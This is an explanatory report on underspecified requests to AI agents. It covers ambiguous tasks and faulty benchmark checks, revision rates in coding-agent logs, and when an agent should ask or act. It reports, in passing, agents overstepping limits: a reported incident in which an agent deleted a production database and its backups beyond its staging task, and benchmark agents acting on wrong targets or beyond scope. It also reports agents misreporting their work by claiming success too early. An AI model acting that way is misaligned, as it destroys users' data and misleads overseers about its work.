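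Many more of the tasks were ambiguous, but Epoch AI did not give a firm figure because its two reviewers could not agree on what counted. One request was to align a text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. One reviewer thought this was ambiguous, and the other thought "align" more naturally referred to the text. It was also unclear which box was the first. With that added, one reviewer found the request fatally ambiguous, while the other thought its meaning could still be guessed. In general, the better a reviewer knew the conventions for a kind of work, the less ambiguous the request seemed. An expert who checks a request may therefore miss gaps that would mislead an agent without the same background.

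In web tasks, the acceptance checks are often at fault. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed the runs that an automatic checker had marked as failures across 165 tasks. Depending on the set-up, 9 to 14 of these runs were successes, and correcting the marks raised the agent's score by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Typically, the agent had given a correct answer in the wrong format or made a correct change that the checker missed. The review did not cover the opposite error, where failed runs are marked as successes. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports errors in 134 of the 229 tasks its researchers examined in the larger WebArena benchmark, which it gives as 58.5% of the tasks examined and 20% of all tasks.

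Customer-service agents work from a standing policy as well as each customer's request, and one vague clause in the policy can affect many tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) traces faults in seven of 50 airline-booking tasks to ambiguous clauses. The benchmark's maintainers had independently revised 29 of the 50, including all seven. For two tasks that depended on the same clause, they allowed a workaround in one and refused it in the other, and added instructions to each task to match. They did not change the clause, so the next task that relies on it will have the same problem.

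An answer key can also contradict a clear request. In a case from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a customer asks an agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent correctly answers $708, but the key lists $1,628 because it includes the reservations the customer wanted to cancel.

### Exact language and wrong statements

Writing requests in a formal language would not remove all these faults, because a precise request can still differ from what was intended. Mathematicians use Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A statement in Lean has only one meaning, and the checker accepts a proof only if it establishes that statement. But as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the checker cannot determine whether the statement is the one somebody meant to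 prove.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared the English and Lean versions of all 488 problems in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark of competition mathematics. The two versions differed for more than half of the problems. About 40% of the Lean statements contained an error, and 16 problems were impossible to prove as written, one of them because of a missing pair of parentheses. Many other Lean statements were easier than the originals. For example, a problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. The Lean version omitted the second part, so a prover could get full credit without finding those cases.

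Some errors come from the formal language itself. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A translator who forgets this can write a statement that looks right but means something else. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks and found 398 faults that a computer could confirm. This number does not give an error rate, because a problem that appears in several versions can be counted more than once. Half of the 398 also come from a single benchmark that declared axioms, which a prover may cite without proof.

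Wrong statements can make provers look either better or worse than they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements of 20 problems with confirmed faults, none of which two AI provers had been able to solve. One prover then solved three of them, and the other solved two. Conversely, the AI system Aristotle solved number 124 in a public list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it did so by finding a trivial proof of a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the proof appeared.

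*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how often errors remain after careful work. Over ten months, experts translated the main results of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand, then reviewed each translation in depth. AI models later found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations (22%).

For another seven papers, the fault was in the published theorem, which omitted an assumption and was false without it. One theorem holds only if a certain quantity is at least 2, because the formula contains the quantity's logarithm, which is zero when the quantity is 1. Nearly all the missing assumptions were trivial, and specialists would supply them without thinking. This report calls writing them down a clarification. The 11 mistranslations are different because the formal version misstated a correct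 request. An overseer can introduce the same kind of error when turning a person's wishes into exact rules.

### How well agents find the gaps

Browning and colleagues had AI models audit statements that people had already checked. *SpecBench* (Hamblin, Jayarajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the faults in a first draft. Its material comes from five large open-source projects, including Kubernetes, React and Rust, where developers must publish a design proposal before making a substantial change, and the projects' experts then criticise it in public.

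The agent receives the original proposal, the project's code and all earlier proposals with their discussions. It has to list omissions, ambiguities, inconsistencies and incorrect claims. Hamblin and colleagues compare its list with the faults that reviewers raised at the time. The agent may name 25% more faults than reviewers raised, so if they raised ten, it may name 13. Faults that a panel of AI models considers important count double. Two AI models judge each match twice, and a match counts if at least three of the four judgements agree.

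The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 44.4%, so it missed more than half of what the reviewers raised, after weighting. The scoring ignores any fault that the reviewers did not mention, and some of the others on the agent's list may have been real. There is no human score for comparison. A single expert might not reach 44% either, because the historical list combines the comments of everyone who joined the discussion. Newer models may do better.

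Agents that audit tasks also raise false alarms. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues on 92 mathematical problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. An overseer would have to dismiss about three false warnings for every correct one, which is tolerable for a single important request but tiresome for hundreds. Agents can also flag too few problems. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, the agents classed fewer tasks as broken than the engineers did. For now, it is sensible to have agents search for gaps and the person who wants the work decide which ones matter.

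### An audit before the work starts

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist covering two separate conditions. A task should be solvable only by an agent with the ability being tested, and a pass should mean that the agent succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks checked, seven violated the first condition and seven the second. In one set of airline tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, because some requests were impossible and the checker accepted an empty reply as a refusal.

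Their checklist and the audits above suggest a short procedure for someone about to hand over a task:

1. Write the acceptance checks before the agent starts. For each check, find the sentence in the request, or the established convention in the project, that supports it. If there is none, add a sentence or drop the check. Then go through the request in the same way and look for sentences that no check covers.
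2. Give the request, without the checks, to at least two readers, of whom one or more may be agents with access to the project. Ask each how they would carry it out and what they would need to know. Where their answers differ, the person who wants the work chooses.
3. Try the checks on an empty result, a plausible but wrong one, and two correct ones that work differently. The first two should fail and the last two should pass.
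4. With many similar tasks, audit a random sample as well as the failures, and report faults as a share of all tasks.

The second step might well have been enough for the drawing menu. A reader who imagined using the menu could have asked what happens to a connector when its shape moves, and the user could have answered in one sentence. Auditors of benchmarks can compare a request with an accepted fix, a reference solution or a published theorem, and researchers who delete details from a request on purpose know what is missing. The same audit would probably find fewer faults in a new task, because there is no correct answer yet to compare the request with.

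An audit would also miss any wish the user had not yet formed, such as the later wish for connectors to stay where they are. When the task was written, the request and the acceptance checks would both have specified rerouting, so an auditor would have found that they matched. Auditing written tasks can therefore reduce the number of clarifications, but it cannot prevent the additions and reversals that begin when someone first tries the result.

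## Counting revisions in records of real use

Analysts can use logs of real work to measure how often people change a request after seeing a result. A coding agent's log typically contains every user message, every reply and every action the agent took, so an analyst can find where a user asked for something different. Separating revisions from reports of agent errors is harder, because most published counts combine them.

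SWE-chat is the largest public collection discussed here. Baumann and colleagues gather it from developers who have installed the logging tool Entire and keep their code in public repositories. In September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions, over three times as many as the first release in April, and more than 229,000 user messages. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

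### What counts as pushback

In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back on 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent on 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a question on only about 3%. Users therefore find most mismatches themselves, usually after the agent has finished a piece of work. The pushback rate was about the same whether the agent wrote all of the code or none of it, and it stayed fairly stable from January to September. It varied more with the kind of work. Among messages about visual interfaces, which would include those about the drawing menu, 74% were pushback.

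These labels match the categories of revision only loosely, as the examples in the labelling instructions show.

| Label in SWE-chat | Example | What the message may be |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | "actually, let's do X instead" | Agent error, clarification or reversal |
| Rejection | "undo that" | Agent error, clarification or reversal |
| Failure report | "I get a 404 now" | Usually an agent error |
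| No pushback | "now add a login page" | Often an addition |

Pushback includes agent errors, and it also leaves out revisions that users make without complaining. A user who writes "change the button color to blue" may be reversing an earlier choice, but the instructions give this as an example of no pushback.

A small AI model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned the labels after reading each conversation up to the message being labelled. Two people independently labelled 90 messages and agreed on whether the message was pushback for 85 of them, and on its type for 80. The model was less reliable, matching settled human labels on 79 of 100 messages for whether the message was pushback and on 67 for its type. Baumann and colleagues chose it because a larger model, which got 83 and 74 right, would have cost far more to run.

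Errors of this size can shift the total. Let *q* be the share of messages that the model labels as pushback, *s* the share of real pushback that it catches, and *f* the share of other messages that it wrongly flags. If *p* is the true share, then *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which gives:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

If the model is right 79% of the time on both kinds of message, then *s* is 0.79, *f* is 0.21, and a measured share of 45.7% corresponds to a true share of about 43%. If most of its mistakes are false alarms, the true share could be far lower.

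### Correcting the work or changing the goal

Baumann and colleagues apply their distinction between correcting the work and changing the goal by giving GPT-5.4 a timeline of each session and asking it to classify the user. An "expert nitpicker" corrects the work while the goal stays the same, a "vague requester" leaves most decisions to the agent, and a "mind changer" revises the goal. Before choosing, the model must list the user's distinct goals, state whether the goal changed and describe how the user responds to the agent. One user they present as a mind changer first wanted to hide a command, then decided to remove it.

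The model found mind changers in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user saved, and in 8.0% of the others. The first group makes up 41% of sessions, so the overall figure is about 6.6%. The rate may be lower in the first group because people who delegate more inspect the code less closely and so notice fewer things they want to change, not because they write better requests. The second group also includes sessions in which the agent wrote no code, which may involve more discussion of what to build.

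The instructions could make the count too low or too high. They tell the model to choose the dominant pattern and not to overweight one incident, so a long session with many precise corrections and a single reversal will probably not count. But a user who finishes one job and starts an unrelated one in the same session might be counted as changing the goal, even though the first specification never changed.

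Mislabelling matters more here because the label is rare. GPT-5.4 agreed with the settled human label in 69 of 100 sessions, but that figure covers all types of user, not just mind changers. Suppose it catches half of the real mind changers. If it also mislabels 3% of the other sessions, a measured share of 6.6% implies a true share of 7.7%. If it mislabels 5% of them, the true share is only 3.6%. The data therefore support "a few per cent of sessions" better than a figure with a decimal place.

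### How much pushback the specification causes

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, by a team based mainly at the University of Notre Dame, examines why users object. It combines 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat's first release with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that saves developers' conversations with their agents. GPT-5.4 read the 20,574 sessions and picked out episodes of misalignment where users pushed back. It then checked each episode against the quoted evidence and rejected nearly half, leaving 16,118. Two reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

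The model gave each episode one cause, or occasionally two:

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent failed to follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| The log does not reveal the cause | 26.9% |
| The instruction was underspecified | 15.4% |
| The agent acted before it had enough information about the project | 11.1% |
| The agent did more than the user requested | 9.5% |
| The agent lost track of something established earlier | 4.3% |
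| The agent's usual practice overrode a stated preference | 2.4% |

The shares add up to 106% because 6% of the episodes have two causes. An episode with an undetermined cause cannot have another label, so no episode appears in both the second and third rows. The specification's share is therefore between about 15%, if it caused none of the undetermined episodes, and about 42%, if it caused them all. If the undetermined episodes had the same mix of causes as the rest, its share would be 21%.

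The true share is probably nearer the bottom of this range. The cause was undetermined in about half of the episodes where the agent wrote faulty code, and in about half of those where it misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. Vague requests seem unlikely to explain most of these undetermined cases. But the true share could also fall outside the range, because the labels are uncertain. The model matched the final human labels for cause in 72 of 100 episodes, and the two people who labelled those episodes had initially agreed on only 65% of them.

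In one episode traced to an underspecified request, a developer asked whether the agent could paginate a page of memes. The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. "Paginate" could reasonably mean either loading on scroll or splitting the memes into separate pages, and the developer apparently wanted separate pages. The follow-up was a clarification, as that term is used here.

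The list of causes has no entry for a developer who changed their mind. The extraction instructions also cover only cases where the agent failed to do what the developer had asked or meant, so they should exclude a plain change of mind. The 15% to 42% range is therefore mostly an estimate for clarifications. Additions and reversals come on top of it, and many never appear as pushback.

One can find how often underspecification causes trouble by multiplying its share of the objections by the number of objections per 100 turns. The result depends heavily on what counts as an objection.

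| Measure | Objections per 100 turns | Share due to the specification | Result per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback in SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions | 46 | 15–42% | 7–19 |
| Notre Dame episodes, agents inside a code editor | 13 | 18–47% | 2–6 |
| Notre Dame episodes, agents run from the command line | 5 | 11–34% | 0.6–1.7 |

The top row is the least certain, because it applies the Notre Dame shares to a different kind of count. SWE-chat supplies most of the command-line sessions in the bottom row, yet the top and bottom rows differ ninefold in the number of objections. An episode can contain several complaints, and it was counted only if it materially held up the work and passed the second check. The top row is the better starting point for an overseer who wants to know how many messages will need a response, while the lower rows are a better guide to breakdowns backed by good evidence.

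Misreadings of the developer's intent may not become a smaller share of breakdowns as agents improve. Breakdowns per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving such misreadings showed no significant trend within either editor or command-line sessions.

### Specifying as the work proceeds

Many users don't try to write a full specification at the start. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) labelled 74,998 messages from 11,579 SpecStory sessions in which people used Cursor or GitHub Copilot inside a code editor. Users asked for something new in only 5.9% of the messages. In 24.8%, they asked the assistant to adjust or refine existing code, and in 7.2% they redirected it because the result ran but was not what they meant. Some messages did both, so the two groups together make up about 29% of the total.

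That 29% includes all three kinds of revision, along with some agent errors. One user asked to go back to a software library the project had used before, which was a reversal. Another had changed the surrounding system by adding a field to the database, and wanted the screens to match. Some revisions also fall outside the 29%. Another 24% of messages reported failures, and Tang and colleagues argue that descriptions of faulty behaviour can introduce constraints the user had never stated.

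Opening messages averaged 1,003 characters, about twice the length of later ones, and 15.9% of them asked for something new, compared with 4.0% of later messages. Redirections made up 0.7% of opening messages and 8.4% of later ones. The redirections in opening messages probably refer to work from an earlier session.

Tang and colleagues call this pattern progressive specification, and it isn't always the result of a mistake. When the agent answers in under a minute, a user may sensibly describe one step, look at the result and then describe the next. Most of the sessions (58%) had three messages or fewer, so many jobs needed little or no revision. But whether the user left out details by accident or by choice, an overseer who checks the final work against the opening message will be using an incomplete specification.

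### Requirements that arrive in later sessions

Counting by session can hide revisions, because users often start a new session to clear the accumulated conversation and then continue the same task. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, reassembled such tasks. They used AI models to find which sessions contributed to the same piece of finished code and to list the requirements still in force at the end. The models had to cite the user messages that supported each requirement. This produced CropChat, a set of 242 tasks from SWE-chat, and a similar set of 56 tasks from one company's private records.

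Across both sets, 87.6% of the tasks relied on at least one user message after the opening one, and about 14% ran over more than one session. Not every late requirement corrects an earlier one, since some are agent proposals that the user approved. The method also misses some changes because it records only the requirements that remained at the end. If a user asked for something and later withdrew it, the list may show neither the request nor the withdrawal.

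Lu and colleagues measured how much of the specification came late by having a model write the requirements again from less evidence. They compared each version with a separate reference list based on the whole record.

| What the model read | Requirements covered, 34 tasks with several sessions | Requirements covered, 20 tasks with one session |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message only | 26% | 49% |
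| First session | 54% | 78% |
| Whole record | 75% | 78% |

Even the whole record yielded only 75% of the requirements, so the 26% does not mean that the other 74% came later. Lu and colleagues attribute most of the missing 25% to strict grading and to questions that had nothing to do with the code. Measured against what the model could recover from the whole record, the opening message supplied about a third of the requirements in tasks with several sessions and about three-fifths in tasks with one. Weighting the two kinds of task by how common they are in CropChat gives an overall figure of roughly three-fifths.

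Lu and colleagues also classified the 40 later sessions of the longer tasks, and found that 33 of them changed the requirements. A session could receive more than one label, and they assigned 76 in total. By their percentages, 28 labels were for new behaviour, 21 for modifying or replacing an earlier requirement, and 14 for clarifying conditions or constraints. Of these studies, this one comes closest to separating additions, reversals and clarifications, although some of the modifications may have been too small to contradict the earlier requirement.

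Even if the 21 modifications all belong to different tasks, they affect only 9% of CropChat's 242 tasks. This figure excludes modifications within a single session, which the study did not classify in this way.

Lu and colleagues selected tasks in two ways that probably raise the figures. They kept only tasks that changed between 100 and 5,000 lines of code, which excluded small jobs that leave less room for late requirements, and they dropped work that users never finished. The lists of requirements seem sound. Four engineers at the company reviewed 28 of the private tasks, with two engineers on each, and accepted the written requirements in all 52 reviews that reached that stage.

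### Stopping the agent to change a requirement

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) counts changed requirements more directly. The company had Claude group 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code by reason.

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
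| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change requirements in the middle of the task | 5% |

New users interrupted the agent on about 5% of turns and experienced users on about 9%. If the mix of reasons was the same for both groups, users interrupted to change a requirement on 0.25% to 0.45% of turns and to supply context or corrections on 1.6% to 2.9%. The second range includes both agent errors and gaps in the request.

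The 0.25% to 0.45% range is a lower bound on how often requirements change, because it counts only users who stepped in while the agent was working. Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, which left users little time to change their minds, and a user who is trying out a result has no reason to interrupt. In SWE-chat, users pushed back ten times as often as they interrupted. If 5% of that pushback also changed a requirement, which is only a guess, it would add more than two changes per 100 turns. The listed reasons also cover only 68% of interruptions, so the rest may include more changes of requirement.

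SWE-chat sessions average about 13 user messages. If each turn has a 0.25% to 0.45% chance of containing an interruption to change a requirement, and these changes are independent, 3% to 6% of sessions of that length would contain at least one. This is close to SWE-chat's figures for mind changers, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the two counts cover different users and define a change differently.

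Users also seem to revise plans before the agent acts on them. Claude Code can present a plan for approval. This action makes up 0.1% of all agent actions in SWE-chat, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues take this to mean that users often redirect the agent after reading its plan and before it changes any code.

### Evidence from outside software

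Users make the same kinds of correction when working with agents that browse the web, but there is much less evidence for this. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to complete 20 tasks each with such an agent. Ten tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, were the same for everyone, and each person chose the other ten. Users could pause the agent at any point, take over and hand control back.

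People took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in the set tasks and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in their own tasks. Totals elsewhere in the study imply that people took a much larger share, about 35% of all steps, so even this basic rate is uncertain.

Participants gave three main reasons for stepping in: the agent had made a mistake or got stuck, it was acting against their preferences, or the website was too awkward for it. Some of the preference cases were agent errors, such as ignoring a price limit the user had stated. Others were clarifications, where the user had left out a detail, such as the brand of toothpaste to buy, and noticed only when the agent was about to choose the wrong one. Guo and colleagues do not report how often each reason occurred, so the study confirms that web users revise their requests but does not give a rate.

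Some participants rarely intervened, while others stepped in often and took turns with the agent. A low rate of intervention may therefore reflect a hands-off user rather than a good specification.

Office work, such as drafting reports or handling email, is even harder to assess. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sees through its public interface for developers, and no other field accounts for more than a few per cent. Anthropic also cannot reliably link these actions into sessions, so it is hard to match a request with its later revision. The coding figures may not apply to office tasks, because a coding agent can run tests on its work and there are no such tests for a report.

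### What the logs leave out

The four public studies above draw all their data from two sets of coding logs contributed by volunteers, SWE-chat and SpecStory, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent samples would be. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from Entire's own repository. In the SpecStory data, 67% of projects have a single contributor, who can change a goal without consulting anyone. A company team may change its requirements less freely, or more often because more people have a say. The tasks that Lu and colleagues examined at a company ran over several sessions as often as the public ones, which is mildly reassuring, but the company tasks all come from one repository.

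Abandoned work is mostly missing from SWE-chat, because the log becomes public only if the user saves some of the resulting code. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average success score would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100 if 20% of all sessions had ended in failure and gone unrecorded. They make no similar estimate for changed goals. Someone who decides they no longer want the result has good reason to abandon it, so the published rates probably leave out many of the most complete changes of goal.

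Users also change agents' code without saying so. In the sessions whose code Baumann and colleagues could trace, users discarded about 30% of the lines that agents wrote. In a check of 100 such deletions, the deleted code did not reappear in any form in 92 cases. Some of the discarded code was probably faulty, some may have been temporary, and some may have done what the user had asked for but no longer wanted, and a count based on messages does not distinguish these cases.

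### Coding one's own logs

An organisation can avoid several of these problems by studying its own records. It should first join sessions that belong to the same task, then draw a random sample of tasks, including abandoned ones and ones that nobody complained about. With 200 independent tasks, an observed rate of 5% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The margin will be wider if many tasks come from the same project. In the Notre Dame data, a session had a 52% chance of a breakdown if the previous session had one, and a 34% chance otherwise.

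For every user message after the first, the coder writes down the requirements that applied just before it and applies the sorting test described earlier. A coder who records an agent error should also copy the earlier sentence that ruled out the result. Polite messages should be tested in the same way as complaints, because many new requirements are phrased as ordinary next steps. The coder also needs a "cannot tell" label, since forced guesses would hide the uncertainty.

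The user can best settle doubtful cases, especially if asked soon after the message. One question is usually enough: "Did you already want this when you wrote the request?" A similar question about large manual edits would catch some of the silent fixes.

An AI model can label a larger sample, but researchers need to check its labels against human ones. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the model's first pass sometimes flagged behaviour that the developer had not objected to, or recorded work as not done when it was only missing from the log. The instructions for the second check listed such mistakes. When the researchers removed the list, the model kept 74% of the candidate episodes instead of 56%, and 27 of the 30 extra ones that they examined were false. Researchers should also read some messages that the model did not flag, because correcting the total with the formula above requires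 estimates of both its false alarms and the revisions it missed.

A study should report each kind of revision separately, along with the number of messages its coders could not classify. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 messages after the opening ones: 60 clarifications, 50 additions, 10 reversals, 80 agent errors, 40 messages that the coders could not classify, and 760 that changed nothing. Revisions then make up between 12% and 16% of the messages, depending on how many of the 40 unclassified messages are revisions. Reversals alone make up between 1% and 5%, so an overseer whose checks would fail after a reversal should resolve those 40 messages before relying on the 1% figure.

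## Deciding whether the agent should ask or act

An audit can find gaps in a request before the work starts, and the user's reactions reveal others once there is a result. In between, an agent often finds that a request has two readings, and it must either ask the person or pick one. A short calculation can guide the choice. It needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the agent's reading is wrong
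- *L*, the cost of undoing the work if the reading is wrong
- *q*, the chance that an answer settles the matter
- *c*, the cost of a question, which is mostly the person's time

If the agent acts at once, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks first, the person pays *c*, and the same expected loss remains whenever the answer doesn't help, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. Asking is therefore cheaper when *c* + (1 − *q*) × *p* × *L* is less than *p* × *L*, which simplifies to:

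*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the agent building the drawing menu assumes that connectors may stay on their old path when a shape moves. This assumption has a 15% chance of being wrong, and an answer from the user has an 80% chance of settling it. A question takes five minutes of the user's time, including the time to get back to what they were doing. If a wrong guess would take 60 minutes to undo, asking saves an average of 0.15 × 0.8 × 60 = 7.2 minutes, which is more than the question takes, so the agent should ask. If it would take 20 minutes, asking saves only 2.4 minutes, so the agent should act and state its assumption, for example by starting its reply with "connectors keep their path when you move a shape". The break-even point is a wrong guess that would take about 42 minutes to undo.

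It matters that the agent shows how it interpreted the task, because the calculation assumes that someone will notice a mistake soon. If noticing takes longer, *L* also includes the harm the mistake causes in the meantime.

Decision theorists call the general form of this calculation the value of information. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate, for each question it might ask, how likely each answer was and how much it would improve the final choice. The agent asked the most valuable question if its value outweighed the burden of asking, and otherwise acted. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative kept asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. Such a threshold depends only on *p*,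 so it would treat the 20-minute and 60-minute mistakes alike. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people follow the same logic when deciding whether to ask for clarification, with uncertainty mattering most when mistakes are serious.

A similar method, in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), satisfied users' preferences in household planning 13–15% better than a model trained to ask questions, while asking a fifth as many questions. It also accounts for corrections that users volunteer. If a user is watching and objects within a minute, *L* stays small, so there is less to gain from asking.

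*p* is the hardest quantity to estimate. The rates in the earlier sections don't measure it, because they count messages, tasks or breakdowns rather than interpretations. An overseer could estimate it by having agents record their assumptions and counting how many of those assumptions users reject.

### Actions that nobody can undo

When an action can't be undone, *L* becomes the value of what is lost. Suppose an agent is about to delete a database that has no backup and would take two working weeks, or 4,800 minutes, to rebuild. With *q* and *c* as before, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 5 ÷ (0.8 × 4,800), or about 0.13%. Some losses, such as private data sent to a public site, can't sensibly be measured in minutes, and in those cases the agent should ask.

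The agent can sometimes reduce *L* instead. If it makes a backup before acting, *L* falls to the time needed to restore the data, provided the backup is out of the agent's reach. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which supplied software that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before release. It deleted the production database and its backups. The user had meant the task to stay within staging, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit.

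Requiring an agent to ask before every irreversible action need not lead to many questions. In its study of agents in use, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its public API appeared irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude made these judgements without seeing the wider systems that customers had built, but even if the true share were several times higher, the rule would not affect most actions.

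### What agents do when details are missing

An agent can apply the calculation only if it notices that there is a second reading. Researchers test whether agents notice by removing information from existing task descriptions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to reduce each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to a summary without the important details. The paper compared three settings. In "Full", the agent received the complete issue. In "Hidden", it received only the summary and could not ask anyone questions. In "Interaction", it received the summary and could question a user simulated by GPT-4o, which had the complete issue and answered only from the information it was given.

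All six models did better when they could ask questions, but none did as well as with the complete issue. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, reaching 89% of its score with the complete issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages overstate how much asking helped, because models can solve some issues from the summary alone. For example, if a model solves 60% of issues with the complete text, 40% from the summary alone, and 50% from the summary when it can ask, it reaches 83% of its full score, but asking recovered only half of what it lost.

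The instructions in that test required the models to ask questions, because the models almost never asked otherwise. In a second test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave each model either a complete issue or a summary and let it decide whether to ask. They tried three prompts, each encouraging questions more strongly than the last. The table shows each model's results with the prompt that made it most accurate.

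| Model | Best prompt | Summaries where it failed to ask | Complete issues where it asked anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 9% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Neutral | 31% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Strong | 66% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | No difference | 100% | 0% |

Half of the issues in this test were summaries that left out details, but most real requests may be clear enough to act on. If 15% of requests had such gaps, about 83% of Claude Sonnet 4's questions would be about those requests, compared with only 15% of Llama's.

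The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably detect missing information more often. The summaries were also vaguer than most naturally vague issues, which tend to include some code or an error message. But the simulated user was patient and usually knew the answer, so asking real people may recover less information.

Ji and colleagues studied tasks where a wrong guess does damage, whereas in Ambig-SWE it only fails a test. Their benchmark covers DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. It has 69 task families, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, each based on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. Each family has 32 prompt variants, which combine four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of precision about its target, and two levels of how far the damage could spread. The correct action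 is the same for every variant in a family. The agents ran without asking for approval of each action, and an automatic check compared the system before and after.

| Agent and model | Correct action and nothing more | Wrong target | Over-scope | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
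| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% |

A wrong-target action changes something other than the intended object. An over-scope action goes further than the task required, for example by using too broad a command. A run can include both, and between 27% and 46% of runs included at least one. The headline figure of 55.8–67.8% is higher because it covers only the runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-V4 got the most tasks right, so a benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first, but it also made the most mistakes and hardly ever asked.

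Vagueness about the target did the most harm. When the request named the target exactly, agents that acted hit a wrong target 9.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% when the description was vaguest. Agents acted almost as often when the possible damage was widespread (64.0% of runs) as when it was contained (65.5%). They therefore responded somewhat to *p* but hardly at all to *L*. But the researchers changed only the wording of the request, so an agent that inspected the system may have had reason to discount the warning.

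The software around the model also affected how often it asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. An overseer may therefore be able to get a model to ask more often by changing only the software around it.

These rates don't predict how often agents make such mistakes in everyday work, because the action or the target is not fully clear in 30 of the 32 variants, and two of the three models are small.

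### Looking for the answer first

Some questions are unnecessary because the answer is already in the project. *RepoMAS* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ProgSpec, a benchmark of 270 tasks in coding, mathematics and answering questions from documents. Of the 1,551 requirements listed for these tasks, 23% appear in the request, 31% follow from the request or from common knowledge in the field, and 46% can be found only through investigation. For example, a request may not mention empty input, but a test in the project shows that the program must return an empty result.

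In the score, a requirement of this last kind counts three times as much as a stated one. GPT-4o-mini scored 38% on its own and 45% with RepoMAS, a system that records each gap it discovers, revises its list of requirements and redoes only the affected work. GPT-5.5 scored 92% on its own and 94% with RepoMAS, so using the stronger model raised the score far more than adding RepoMAS did. GPT-5.5 was also the judge and may have favoured its own answers.

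A strong agent can therefore reduce *p* a good deal before it decides whether to ask. But Song and colleagues left out any requirement that the available material did not support, including optional design choices, so the 92% does not cover gaps that only the user can fill. For example, the drawing program's code might show how existing arrows behave, but not that this user would later find rerouting distracting.

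An agent that investigates also needs a point at which to give up. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for the chance that another search will succeed. Let *r* be the chance that the records contain the answer, and *a* the chance that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

*ra*(1 − *a*)ᵏ ÷ (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *a*)ᵏ)

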